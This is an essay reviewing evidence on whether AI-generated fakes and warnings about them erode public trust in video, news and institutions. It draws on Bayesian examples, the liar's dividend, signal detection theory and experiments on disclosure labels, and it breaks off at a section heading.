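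Once the definitions are clear, the two sides disagree about fewer facts than their titles suggest. Both take seriously the evidence linking social media to hate crimes, but they differ over whether effects build up. Budak and colleagues think harm is unlikely to accumulate in typical news consumers because effects on attitudes fade quickly, while Bak-Coleman and colleagues think repeated exposure can make effects stable. *Thinking clearly about misinformation* (Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2024) adds that many separate falsehoods can feed a single story, which then reaches people who never saw any of those falsehoods. Long studies that follow the same people could settle whether effects fade. It is harder to establish whether stories travel in this way, but researchers could trace a claim from fringe sites into mainstream coverage.

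They also differ over how strong the evidence of causation is. Baird and colleagues think it is robust for some outcomes and cite research on compliance with public health rules during the pandemic. Tay and colleagues describe one such study. Cable channels' positions in the lineup vary more or less at random between American towns and affect how many people watch them. The researchers used this variation to show that exposure to unreliable news reduced social distancing. Because the study compared places, it may have captured some spillover between neighbours that a trial of individuals would miss. But the unreliable source was Fox News, a television channel, so the result falls outside what the *Nature* review set out to assess.

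The evidence is weaker for trust than for beliefs. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025), a consensus statement by the American Psychological Association, finds that misinformation typically has very large effects on beliefs and considerably smaller ones on attitudes. It does describe a laboratory experiment in which people who read a COVID-19 conspiracy theory came to trust institutions less than people who had read nothing. The experiment shows that such a text can lower trust for a time, but not that the loss lasts or spreads.

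The sceptical review doesn't test the claim about trust. Budak and colleagues list falling trust in media and institutions among the possible harms of social media but mark it as outside their scope, so their review isn't evidence that trust is safe. They concede that the mere availability of misinformation might reduce public trust, especially if people exaggerate how much there is. Americans seem to exaggerate it, estimating that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation, many times what researchers find. But if this exaggeration is what reduces trust, repeating alarming claims about misinformation could reduce it further.

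People would still disagree about the burden of proof even if they accepted the same facts. Budak and colleagues want those who blame social media for broad harms to support the claim with experiments. Baird and colleagues answer that gaps in evidence don't show that harms are absent, since platforms withhold data and nobody could ethically expose half a country to disinformation during an election. Bak-Coleman and colleagues question whether governments need causal evidence before they act, and warn that waiting has risks too. The evidence required should depend on the proposed action. Adding a yes-or-no field for AI use to political ad archives, as Brennen and colleagues propose, would take little effort and help test both sides' claims, so it needs a much weaker case than removing lawful posts would.

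The number of papers on each side is a poor guide to the weight of evidence, because the same people wrote several of them. Stephan Lewandowsky co-wrote the Tay, Ecker and Bak-Coleman papers and advised Baird's team. Nyhan led one of the Facebook experiments that the *Nature* review cites.

### Can anyone refute the claim?

A sceptic may object that someone who believes in a hidden loss of trust can explain away any null result. They can say that the study was too small, that the harm spilled over into the comparison group, that it hasn't appeared yet, or that it fell on people nobody surveyed. Any of these could be true. But if they would offer one whatever the researchers found, no evidence could count against their claim.

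The objection is sound, and such a claim also limits what its proponents can argue. If every possible result is equally likely with or without the harm, no result can support the claim either. Someone who says that surveys can't detect the loss can't cite a bad survey as confirmation. Sceptics are limited in the same way. Budak and colleagues call the question of social media's aggregate effect on society "probably unanswerable", as it is for television. If they are right, sceptics can't show that the effect is small.

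But one method may detect a harm that another can't. Felton predicts that if spillover makes the harm larger, studies that treat whole schools or towns should find bigger effects per person than studies that treat individuals. If they don't, the spillover argument is much weaker. Felton cites one recent trial that randomised whole groups and found suggestive evidence of larger effects. However, only about a third of the other group members who were supposed to leave social media did so, so the result is hard to interpret.

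Such trials are expensive because people in the same town tend to resemble one another, so each extra person adds less information. Suppose researchers reduce exposure to AI fakes in 100 towns, leave another 100 alone, and survey 100 people in each. If the correlation between people in the same town is 0.02, the 10,000 people in each group are worth only

10,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.02) ≈ 3,360

independent ones. The minimum detectable effect rises from 2.0 points to 3.4, and the trial would miss a 3-point loss about three times in ten. It would also miss any loss that comes through national news, which reaches all 200 towns.

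For harms like that, researchers have to combine different kinds of evidence. Felton gives the example of smoking and lung cancer, where scientists reached a firm conclusion from several imperfect lines of evidence. This works only if the studies have different weaknesses, because ten surveys that all fail to separate cause from effect are little better than one.

A testable claim about trust has to specify in advance which indicator will change, in which group, by when and by how much. For instance, someone might predict that by the end of 2028, the share of adults under 30 who accept genuine footage from an election office will fall, and will fall by at least 5 percentage points more in states where campaigns use AI video heavily than in states where they don't. The footage has to be genuine and the office reliable, because otherwise the viewers' doubt might be justified.

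To test this, researchers would need surveys before and after in both kinds of state, with about 3,100 people in each of the four samples, and more if answers vary a lot between states. If the 90% confidence interval excluded an extra fall of 5 points, the prediction would have failed. An interval from −6 to 0 would leave the question open. If the prediction failed, the person who made it could not blame spillover between states, because they chose a comparison they expected to show the loss. If they think national news has lowered trust equally everywhere, they would need to say so beforehand and choose another comparison, such as a country with fewer fakes. A national trend alone would be a weaker test, since it would reflect sampling error and every other cause of changing trust.

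A sceptic who says the harm is negligible should have to be just as specific. They can name the largest loss they would still call negligible and accept an equivalence test against it.

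## How can trust fall while beliefs and votes stay the same?

A person can lose confidence in genuine evidence without ever believing a fake, if forgery becomes likely enough that a careful viewer has to allow for it. A short calculation shows how this could happen while votes and average beliefs stay the same.

### When a genuine video is no longer enough

Suppose a viewer gives even odds that a politician took a bribe. If the politician took it, there is an 80% chance that a genuine video will come out. If not, there is a probability f that somebody will forge one. (Assume that nobody forges a video of a bribe that did happen.) The viewer can't tell a forgery from the real thing. After seeing a video, the viewer should believe in the bribe with probability

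(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × f) = 0.8 / (0.8 + f)

If f is 1%, the viewer should be about 99% sure of the bribe. If f rises to 20%, that falls to 80%. Suppose the viewer votes against a politician only when at least 90% sure. A genuine video then changes the vote only while f is below about 9%. Because 80% is the correct estimate when f is 20%, a viewer who is no longer swayed by the video has made no mistake and believes nothing false.

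The table follows the viewer through 1,000 such politicians, 500 of whom took a bribe.

| | f = 1% | f = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine videos | 400 | 400 |
| Forged videos | 5 | 100 |
| Belief in the bribe after seeing a video | 99% | 80% |
| Guilty politicians who lose the viewer's vote | 400 | 0 |
| Innocent politicians who lose the viewer's vote | 5 | 0 |
| Average belief in a bribe, over all 1,000 | 50% | 50% |

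The number of votes changed by forgeries falls from 5 to 0, so anyone counting them might conclude that the problem had gone away. Average belief stays the same, because the viewer is less sure of guilt after seeing a video but slightly more suspicious when no video appears (20% instead of 17%), and these changes cancel out. The harm is that 400 guilty politicians keep votes they would otherwise have lost, which on polling day looks as if nothing had happened. An experiment that showed forgeries to some voters and not to others would miss this, because the forgeries no longer change anyone's vote. To detect it, researchers would have to show people genuine evidence and test whether it persuades them less than it used to.

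The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the 90% threshold. A viewer should demand that much certainty if voting out an innocent politician does nine times as much harm as voting out a guilty one does good. Other decisions require far less certainty. Someone who hears a flood warning should probably leave home even if the warning is only 10% likely to be right, so a fall from 99% to 80% would not change that decision. The mechanism mainly threatens decisions that require near-certainty, such as convicting a defendant or removing an official.

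The philosopher Don Fallis, in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), describes the underlying change as a fall in how much information videos carry. His measure, which Atencia-Linares and Artiga set out in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (2022), is the chance of seeing the video if the event happened divided by the chance of seeing it if the event didn't. In the example, this ratio drops from 80 to 4. Fallis compares deepfakes to harmless king snakes that have the same coloured bands as venomous coral snakes. As king snakes become more common, a predator can learn less from the bands, even though the coral snakes haven't changed.

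The number of known fakes is a poor proxy for f because f is a probability. Harris (2022) argues in *Real Fakes* that a likely fake can undermine knowledge even if nobody makes it. In one of Harris's examples, a politician's opponents are about to forge a video of the politician using a slur, but cancel the plan when a genuine one turns up. No forgery exists, but a viewer who believes the genuine video could easily have been deceived by a fake. The likelihood of a fake depends on motive as well as ability, so it is higher for a video of a slur than for one of a platitude. If Harris is right, video loses most of its value as evidence of misconduct by powerful people, where the public needs it most.

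Viewers also have to estimate f. If forgeries appear 1% of the time but a viewer thinks the figure is 20%, the viewer will be 80% sure when 99% would be correct. This is misplaced distrust, like that of the parents who refused the MMR vaccine. A viewer who correctly estimates f at 20% is trusting intelligently, and the harm is that video has become less trustworthy. Guilty politicians benefit equally in both cases, but better information about how rare forgeries are would help only the mistaken viewer.

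### Recordings as a check on liars

Most of what people know about public events comes from what others tell them. Rini (2020) argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* that recordings keep this testimony reliable in two ways. They correct false statements, as when a tape from June 1972 revealed President Nixon ordering the CIA to interfere in the FBI's Watergate inquiry. They also deter people from lying, since anyone who speaks about a public event knows that somebody may have filmed it. Rini thinks the deterrent matters more, and that its gradual loss is the gravest danger of deepfakes.

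Suppose an official would gain 10 points of support by lying and lose 50 if exposed, and there is a 40% chance that somebody has a recording. If recordings always convince the public, the expected loss from lying is 0.4 × 50 = 20 points, so a calculating official tells the truth. If recordings convince the public only a fifth of the time, the expected loss is 4 points, and the official gains by lying. Nobody in this example has made or believed a fake, so a database of AI incidents would contain nothing about it.

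No one knows how much recordings deter lying in practice. Rini suspects that false testimony has become much rarer since recording became widespread, but supports this with anecdotes rather than measurements. If the deterrent was always weak, losing it would do less harm.

People who have been caught on tape can benefit too. Rini imagines Nixon claiming that someone had fabricated the tape with voice-cloning software, a claim nobody would have found plausible in 1974. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the benefit of such a claim the liar's dividend. They expect that as the public learns convincing fakes are possible, some people will escape accountability by calling genuine recordings fake.

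A bare denial shouldn't persuade anyone, because guilty and innocent politicians would both issue one. The liar benefits because the denial has become plausible. When f was 1%, the viewer in the example would have remained 99% sure after hearing the denial, but with f at 20%, the viewer is only 80% sure and doesn't act. A denial can also work when forgeries are rare, if it makes people think forgeries are common, though only experiments can show whether real voters respond this way.

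The dividend should be largest among the politician's own supporters. Suppose supporters initially put the chance of a bribe at 20% and opponents put it at 80%. When f is 1%, a video makes supporters 95% sure and opponents more than 99% sure, so both groups pass the 90% mark. When f is 20%, supporters reach only 50% while opponents reach 94%. Rini predicts that disputes over possible deepfakes will divide people along party lines, and the calculation shows that this could happen even if everyone reasoned perfectly. Opponents would vote against the politician, as most would have anyway, and supporters would stay loyal, so the election result would be much the same as if no video had come out.

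Rini also describes a case in which doubt about a recording had visible consequences. In late 2018 Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, appeared in a video after a stroke and months out of public view. Some opponents claimed the video was a deepfake. It was probably genuine, but Rini writes that the accusation contributed to a failed coup attempt. But Bongo's long absence had already made people suspicious, so it is hard to know how much the idea of deepfakes added.

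### When bad goods drive out good ones

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described how hidden defects can ruin a market. Suppose half the used cars for sale are good and worth $10,000 to a buyer, and half are bad and worth $2,000. Buyers can't tell which is which, so they offer the average, $6,000. Owners of good cars, who want at least $8,000, refuse to sell. Buyers realise only bad cars are left, and the price falls to $2,000. Good cars still exist and people still want them, but nobody trades them.

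Genuine evidence could disappear in a similar way, because producing it is risky. A clerk who films a bribe may lose their job, and has less reason to take that risk if nobody will act on the video. Suppose the chance that a genuine video appears drops from 80% to 40%, while f stays at 20%. A viewer who sees a video should now be 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2) ≈ 67% sure, down from 80%, even though forgeries are no more likely than before.

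Atencia-Linares and Artiga give a reason to expect trust in video to stop falling before video becomes worthless. A harmless snake with a venomous snake's colours benefits from them only while predators avoid those colours. Forgers likewise depend on people trusting video, so they have less reason to forge as trust falls, and genuine and fake recordings should settle into a balance. Falling prices don't deter sellers of bad cars in Akerlof's market in the same way, because the owner of a bad car is still happy to sell it for $2,000.

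This argument assumes that forgers want to be believed, but some don't. Harris describes a style of propaganda, usually associated with Russia, that spreads contradictory stories so that people hesitate to believe anything. A propagandist with that aim gains as trust falls, so has no reason to stop.

If people reason well, their loss of trust should also be limited to the subject of the deception. Harris points out that lies on a used-car lot cast doubt on claims about the cars there but not on claims about unrelated matters. In the same way, forged clips of politicians are no reason to doubt a friend's holiday video. People who come to distrust all video because of political fakes overgeneralize in the way that worried Easton.

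### Discernment and response bias

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate two reasons why people might reject more true items. They may have become worse at telling true from false, which is a loss of discernment. Or they may have changed their response bias, which is their general tendency to believe or disbelieve items regardless of whether they are true.

The theory assumes that each item gives a person some impression of how credible it is. True items seem more credible on average, but the two sets of impressions overlap, like two bell curves whose peaks are some distance apart. The person accepts every item above a cut-off. Discernment is the distance between the peaks, and response bias depends on where the cut-off lies. The usual measure of discernment, called d prime, is

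d′ = z(share of true items accepted) − z(share of false items accepted)

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve.

Suppose people accept 80% of true items and 30% of false ones. Their discernment, d′, is 0.842 − (−0.524), or about 1.37. Some years later they accept 60% of true items and 13% of false ones, so d′ is 0.253 − (−1.126), or about 1.38. Discernment has hardly changed, but the cut-off for accepting an item has risen by about 0.6 standard deviations, and people now reject 40% of true items instead of 20%.

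The difference would barely show on a test with equal numbers of true and false items, where people would judge 75% of the items correctly at first and 73.5% later. But false items are a small minority of what most people see. If 950 of 1,000 items were true, people would at first accept 760 true items and 15 false ones, and later accept 570 true items and 6 or 7 false ones. They would avoid about 8 false beliefs but lose 190 true ones, which could be worthwhile only if accepting a false item were more than 20 times as bad as rejecting a true one.

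Some descriptions of the danger leave out this loss of trust. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists "epistemic erosion" among the risks that accumulate, and describes it as growing difficulty in distinguishing truth from fiction. An investigator who tested only for that difficulty would find nothing wrong in the example.

Greater suspicion is least useful when people have no discernment. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the evidence, cites research in which people could tell deepfakes from real videos no better than chance. Their d′ is then zero, so someone suspicious enough to reject half of all deepfakes will also reject half of all genuine videos.

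### Do people judge the video or its source?

Unlike the viewer in the bribe example, real viewers usually know something about where a video came from. Harris compares trusted channels to neighbours a family knows, whose Halloween sweets children could safely accept even if rumours of poisoned sweets were true. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, adds that belief in a fake does not necessarily depend on its technical quality, so better software need not make people easier to fool.

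A good newsroom can largely restore the ratio. Suppose it rejects 19 of every 20 forgeries, which brings f for the videos it publishes back to 1%, but can confirm only half of the genuine videos. A viewer who sees a video there should be 98% sure of the bribe, but the public would see genuine video of only 40% of real bribes instead of 80%. Harris acknowledges that people who restrict themselves to trusted channels have fewer chances to learn true things. The reply also assumes that people can tell which channels deserve trust, and the split between supporters and opponents returns if they trust different newsrooms.

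Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, argues that recordings were reliable because the people who film, edit and publish them follow shared rules and punish those who break them, not because of the technology alone. Habgood-Coote accepts that deceptive deepfakes weaken video as evidence, but sees the problem as one of enforcing those rules. Enforcement only works if someone can identify the offender. A newspaper can dismiss a photographer who fakes a picture, but it cannot punish whoever runs an anonymous account.

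Habgood-Coote also observes that Fallis describes only a change of degree, which doesn't support talk of losing touch with a common reality. The ratio does change only by degree, but such a change can determine whether someone acts. The viewer who goes from 99% to 80% sure still thinks the bribe probably happened, but no longer acts on that belief.

Rini thinks recordings can settle disputes over testimony only if people don't have to take anyone's word for the recordings. Habgood-Coote notes that, on this view, anyone who proposes ranking videos by source concedes that video has become another kind of testimony. But this may matter less than Rini thinks, because people can check several sources against one another. Two independent pieces of evidence with a ratio of 4 each have a combined ratio of 16, enough to make the viewer 94% sure.

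Pieces of evidence have to be independent to corroborate each other. In 2016 Donald Trump's campaign denied that its manager had grabbed a reporter, and said no camera had caught it. Reporters then found two videos from different angles. Rini thinks the videos settled the matter because nobody could have faked two matching ones so quickly. If one forger can produce both angles overnight, the second video adds almost no evidence to the first.

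### Why photographs survived

People have faked photographs for more than a century, but photographs are still useful as evidence. Stalin's retouchers removed disgraced comrades one by one from a 1926 group portrait until only Stalin was left. Photoshop later made retouching much easier. Habgood-Coote quotes the philosopher Dominic Lopes, who doesn't think digital photography has been a catastrophe and credits the professions that punish manipulation for this.

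Rini replies that when a photograph looked suspicious, people could ask for video of the same event, but they have no similar recording to consult when the video itself is in doubt. Software can also produce fakes in bulk and tailor them to a particular challenge. The argument from history therefore works only if whatever protected photographs will also protect video. But Rini underrates other checks, such as bank records, which can confirm a bribe whether or not anyone filmed it.

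Atencia-Linares and Artiga explain more fully why faked images have remained a minority. Most people who take pictures want them to be accurate, and so do the people who look at them, as with photos advertising a holiday flat. Communities also punish some cheats, and faking a picture takes more effort than taking an honest one. In 2022, a convincing deepfake still required a graphics processor, editing and dubbing skills, and a lot of good footage. Atencia-Linares and Artiga concede that viewers might respond to video differently if honest and dishonest images became equally easy to make.

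Convincing fakes had become cheap to make by 2024, so cost protects against them much less than it did when Atencia-Linares and Artiga wrote. The shared interest in accurate pictures remains for holiday flats but was never strong in political scandals, where somebody usually gains from a false picture. Atencia-Linares and Artiga also argue, correctly, that trusting images can be worthwhile even if most are fake, as long as believing a fake does little harm, as with funny cat videos. But this doesn't help with decisions that require 90% certainty.

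Rini warned in 2020 that within a few years people might have little reason to trust what strangers tell them, but Simon and Altay saw little sign of widespread doubt in 2025. The evidence so far favours the critics on how fast trust would fall, though a slower decline is still possible.

### Can authentication restore the value of video?

Detection software looks for traces of forgery, and Rini sees two problems with relying on it. Forgers can train their own systems to evade the detector, and corrections rarely reach as many people as the original fake. Authentication avoids the first problem by marking genuine recordings instead of looking for fake ones. For example, a camera could attach a cryptographic signature to each file so that anyone could check whether it has been altered since.

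Suppose half of all genuine videos carry such a signature, and forgers attach one to 1% of their fakes. With f at 20%, a signed video of the bribe appears 40% of the time if the bribe happened and 0.2% of the time if it didn't, so a viewer who sees one should be more than 99% sure that it happened. An unsigned video appears 40% of the time if the bribe happened and 19.8% of the time if it didn't, so a viewer who sees one should be only 67% sure, compared with 80% before signatures existed.

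Authentication can therefore restore the value of some recordings while reducing the value of the rest. It also depends on viewers checking signatures and trusting whoever issues them, and on nobody defeating the system by staging a scene or pointing a signing camera at a screen. Bystanders with old phones would be among the last to have signing cameras, yet Rini notes that smartphone videos of police brutality against Black people in the United States have helped marginalised groups confront a public that didn't believe them.

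## Has AI-made content been shown to lower trust?

Experiments show that AI-made content can lower people's trust in a particular video, article or source, usually by a small amount. There is much less evidence that it lowers trust in institutions. Several of the clearest effects came from telling people about AI fakes, without trying to deceive them with one.

### Doubt without deception

In 2018 the news site BuzzFeed published a deepfake in which Barack Obama seemed to insult Donald Trump. Halfway through, the comedian Jordan Peele appeared on screen and revealed that the voice was his. British researchers later showed 2,005 adults either the full video or one of two short clips without the reveal, and asked whether Obama had ever called Trump the name used in the video.

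The clips did not deceive more people than the full video did. About 15% of those who saw the shorter clip said that Obama had used the insult, as did 17% of those who saw the reveal. But 36% of people who saw a clip said they didn't know, compared with 27.5% of those who saw the reveal. People who didn't know also trusted news on social media less, by 0.175 points on a four-point scale, after allowing for how much they had trusted it beforehand. The researchers multiplied the two differences to estimate how far the clips lowered trust by making people unsure:

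0.085 × (−0.175) ≈ −0.015 points

The experiment, published in 2020, is weak evidence that deepfakes erode trust, although it is often cited for that claim and the 95% interval for this figure excludes zero. The researchers randomly assigned the videos, but not who ended up unsure, so the unsure may have been less trusting for some other reason. The clips' remaining effect on trust was +0.005, which makes the total effect about −0.01 points, with a standard error of roughly 0.03. Simply comparing the groups would have shown no statistically significant effect. Since nobody watched an unrelated video, the reveal may also have raised trust instead of the clips lowering it.

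Deepfakes don't seem to mislead people more than cruder fakes do. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes experiments with 5,724 Americans in 2020, some of whom saw an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren. The deepfake video deceived about 42% of its viewers, and the same story was no less deceptive as text, audio or a skit by an impersonator. Synthetic video has improved a lot since then, so the comparison needs repeating.

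A flawed deepfake can make true information less credible. In *Is Seeing Believing*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) gave 365 American participants a recorded lesson about viruses, replacing the presenter's face, voice or both with synthetic versions for some of them. The words stayed the same and people learned about as much, but those who saw or heard the synthetic versions found the lesson less credible. The team collected its data in 2023, and the effect seems to depend on visible or audible flaws, which newer software produces less often. Better deepfakes might lower trust less in this way while deceiving more people.

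PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports experiments in the United States and the Netherlands in which radical right-wing deepfakes damaged the reputations of the politicians shown in them, even among viewers who realised the videos were fake. This harms the politicians, but it is different from a loss of trust in video or in politics generally.

Written text gives readers even fewer clues. In *Trust in Disinformation Narratives*, Song, Suau and Santos Silva (2025) asked 1,601 people in Spain and the United Kingdom to rate fake news articles on gender, climate change and COVID-19. Whether ChatGPT or a person had written an article made no significant difference to how much people trusted it. Trust did vary with the reader's age and politics and with the article's topic.

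### When politicians call true reports fake

American researchers tested the liar's dividend in five survey experiments between February 2021 and November 2022, with 15,287 participants in all. Each participant read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four politicians no longer in office had made an offensive remark. Some then read a statement, written by the researchers, in which the politician dismissed the report as fake. The politician either said nobody can tell what is true any more or blamed political opponents, depending on the version.

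When participants had read about the scandal, the two statements raised support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations compared with saying nothing. In the first experiment, the share of people unwilling to support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. The statements also won over some supporters of the other party.

The tactic mostly failed when participants had watched the scandal on video. Three of four tests found no detectable gain. The fourth found a gain of 0.14 standard deviations for politicians who blamed their opponents, in an experiment run just after the 2022 midterms. This failure fits the bribe example if viewers think video is hard to forge, because the denial then gives them little reason to doubt what they saw. But that belief may not last. The share of participants who had never heard of software that fakes video fell from 22% in the first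 experiment to 8% by November 2022. Convincing fakes became cheap to make after that, so these results are weak evidence of how voters would respond to the same denial in 2026.

The researchers had expected false claims of fakery to lower trust in the media as well. In four experiments that compared the claim with silence, they detected no such effect. In the fifth, they compared it with an apology, and trust in the media was 0.12 standard deviations lower after the claim. But trust was also 0.09 standard deviations lower after a plain denial that didn't mention fakes, and the researchers couldn't statistically distinguish the two differences. Both may exist because an apology raises trust in the media by confirming that the reporters were right.

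The researchers also could not show that claiming a report is fake wins more support than simply denying it. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations and could have been due to chance. Politicians clearly gain support by denying written reports, but it is less clear that they gain it because people have heard of AI fakes. Either way, a guilty politician can keep support while trust in the media stays the same, so neither a trust survey nor an election result would reveal this harm.

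### Trusting a newspaper less and reading it more

*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on stated trust and actual behaviour, which took place at the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German newspaper. In early 2025, 17,199 readers accepted an invitation to take a short picture quiz. Half had to pick the AI-generated picture in each of three pairs. The others saw similar pictures, all genuine, and had to name the countries where they were taken. In the AI quiz, 28% of answers were correct, compared with 88% in the other quiz.

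Readers who took the AI quiz became 0.31 standard deviations more worried about disinformation. Their trust in news outlets and social media platforms fell by about 0.05 standard deviations, equivalent to 2.5 percentage points on a yes-or-no question with evenly split answers. (Campante and colleagues estimated a fall of 0.1 standard deviations in a 2025 version of the paper.) Their trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* also fell, but only by 0.02 points from 2.91 on a scale with a maximum of 3.

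Yet these readers used the newspaper more. The team could follow the browsing of about 6,000 of them, and in the first three days, those who had taken the AI quiz made about 2.5% more daily visits, or roughly one extra visit every nine days for the average reader. Five months later, the share who still subscribed was 1.1 percentage points higher in the AI-quiz group, and the cancellation rate was about a third lower. Stated trust in the paper had also fallen slightly within this smaller group, so the drop in trust and the rise in use occurred among the same set of readers.

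Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which fakes make every source less accurate but harm careful sources least. Suppose a reader combines a newspaper's account of an event with one from social media, and weights each by the inverse of its error variance, a measure of how far it tends to be wrong. If the variances are 1 and 2, the newspaper gets

1 / (1 + 1/2) ≈ 67%

of the weight. AI fakes then add 2 to the variance of social media but only 0.5 to that of the newspaper, whose journalists catch most of them. The newspaper's weight becomes

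(1/1.5) / (1/1.5 + 1/4) ≈ 73%

although it is less accurate than before. If its journalists caught so few fakes that its own variance rose by more than 1, its weight would fall instead.

This complicates the use of surveys as a proxy for trust. A poll of these readers would have recorded a loss, while the newspaper's subscription records showed a gain. Both would have been correct, because the poll would have measured how good readers thought the paper was, while subscriptions depended on how good they thought it was compared with everything else.

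The evidence for this gain is limited. It rests on about 35 fewer cancellations, and the 95% interval for retention runs from roughly 0.3 to 2.1 points. The extra visits came from heavy readers, while light readers showed no increase. Nearly all the participants already subscribed to a newspaper they trusted, and people without one might respond differently.

The effects on attitudes may not have lasted. In February 2026 the team surveyed a different sample of 1,683 people and found no difference in concern or trust between those who had received the treatment and those who hadn't. Some of them may have seen the material about five months earlier, because *Süddeutsche Zeitung* readers were also the subject of a second trial in September 2025, according to its registration, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025). The survey was large enough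 to rule out a rise in concern close to 0.31 standard deviations. It could not show whether a small fall in trust had lasted, because its minimum detectable effect for trust in the newspaper was about 0.16 standard deviations, three times the original fall. The increase in visits to the newspaper's site faded faster, and the team could not distinguish it from zero in any five-day period after the first.

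### What labels do

Readers who can't tell that a machine wrote an article can still react to a label saying so. Toff and Simon (2023) found that people trusted real AI-generated journalism less when a label disclosed the use of AI, even though they did not judge it less accurate or fair. Listing an article's sources reduced the effect. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment in which the label "AI-generated" made headlines seem less accurate, whether or not they were true and whether or not AI had written them.

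To test whether a fuller explanation would help, Prajod and colleagues asked 40 people to read news articles that ChatGPT had lightly edited or largely written. Some articles had no disclosure, some had one line at the top, and some had a paragraph about what the AI had done and how human editors had checked it. Only the paragraph lowered trust scores and made people less willing to subscribe. Around two-thirds of participants still preferred detailed disclosures.

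The experiment also measured trust through behaviour. Participants could spend tokens, which they believed were scarce, to see where an article's information came from. They checked more often after a one-line disclosure than with no disclosure, even though the one-line disclosure hadn't changed their answers to the trust questionnaire. They checked most often after a detailed disclosure. This suggests that behaviour can reveal a loss of trust that a questionnaire misses, the reverse of the German result. But participants said afterwards that they checked mainly because the topic interested them, and a sample of 40 provides only limited evidence.

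In two survey experiments with 7,579 Americans, every label that researchers put on misleading AI-generated images reduced belief in them, as such labels should. But labelling accurate material can do harm. A newspaper that discloses a minor use of AI may lose trust it deserved to keep, while a rival that hides heavier use loses none. If readers punish disclosure rather than poor work, editors have a reason to disclose less, and the public then knows less about which newspapers to trust.

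### Is the alarm worse than the fakes?

If a label can lower trust in an article that hasn't changed, general warnings about AI could lower trust in media that contain no AI. Far more people hear such warnings than see a political deepfake. Simon and Altay cite a survey of eight countries in which 84% of people were concerned about AI being used to create fake content.

Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) tested a typical warning in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*. They filmed an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional treatment, and made a deepfake of the same speech. Each of 1,396 Americans saw one version, and half also saw a notice above the video saying that computers could now make people appear to say things they had never said.

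Among people who saw the deepfake, the notice raised the share who called it fake from 24% to 35%. But it also made people more likely to call the real video fake, and they still could not tell the two apart. In signal detection terms, the notice changed their response bias but not their discernment.

A second experiment used a genuine 2002 clip in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect abortion rights. All 1,925 participants knew his party. Those who saw the warning against deception were more likely to think the clip was fake. The warning also affected which position they thought he held, leaving them less well informed about him.

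Ternovski and colleagues chose both speeches because they were surprising, and put the warning directly above them. Viewers could reasonably have taken the warning as a hint that something was wrong with that video. A newspaper article about deepfakes, read a week before seeing an ordinary speech, would probably cause less doubt.

Warnings that don't mention AI can also have this effect. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong to test fact-checks, tips for spotting false news, and news coverage of misinformation. All three interventions reduced belief in false information but also made accurate information seem less credible.

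Talk of misinformation may also affect how people see democracy. Mortenson, Nisbet and Garrett (2026) analysed a national survey that questioned a panel of Americans eight times around the 2020 election. People were less satisfied with American democracy when they thought misinformation was more common or more persuasive to others, according to *New Research Shows Perceptions of Online Misinformation May Undermine Satisfaction with Democracy*, a summary from Northwestern CCPP, the research centre where two of them work. *The presumed influence of election misinformation on others* had reported a similar link in a single survey of 2,474 Americans. Surveys alone can't show which came first, since people unhappy with an election may conclude that misinformation fooled other people.

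The team therefore ran a large survey experiment during the 2022 midterms. Messages about online misinformation lowered satisfaction with democracy even when they described misinformation as relatively rare. This suggests that merely raising the subject can do harm, so reassuring people that misinformation is rare, as Budak and colleagues' argument might encourage, could backfire. But the messages were not about AI, and satisfaction with democracy is not the same as trust, since a voter can be dissatisfied with how democracy works and still accept an honest vote count.

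Whether alarm does more damage than fakes depends on reach as well as strength. Suppose that 5% of voters see a deceptive deepfake and lose 0.10 standard deviations of trust, while 80% hear warnings and lose 0.02. Averaged over all voters, the fakes cost

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

and the warnings cost

0.80 × 0.02 = 0.016

so the warnings do about three times as much damage, although each does a fifth as much to the person who hears it. These numbers are invented, and no experiment has put a deepfake and a news report about deepfakes side by side in realistic conditions and measured trust after each. The claim that alarm is worse is plausible, but it remains unproven.

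A loss of trust caused by warnings about AI fakes is still partly a result of AI, because people would hear fewer warnings if there were no fakes. Whether the fakes or the warnings cause the loss matters mainly for choosing a response. Removing fakes should help if they are the cause, but if warnings are, a removal campaign could make matters worse by publicising the fakes. If video has become less reliable, some of the loss of trust is also justified.

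Some warnings do help. Peele's reveal left people less unsure than the clips did, perhaps because it identified the fake, whereas Ternovski's notice told people only that fakes exist. In one of the liar's dividend experiments, a fact-check of the politician's false claim erased most of the gain in support. A researcher writing in The Conway Daily Sun reports that written information and interactive games both improved people's ability to spot political deepfakes. This does not necessarily contradict Ternovski and colleagues, because a person who calls every video fake will spot all the deepfakes. People became better at telling real videos from fake ones only if they still accepted genuine videos as often as before.

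There is also strong evidence that AI can correct false beliefs. In 2024 the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with a chatbot, which responded to the evidence each person gave, reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20% on average. The reduction lasted at least two months, far longer than the German readers' extra visits. But whoever operates a chatbot can use the same persuasive ability for their own ends, and in Hackenburg's experiments the most persuasive models also made less accurate claims.

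### From one viewer to a whole society

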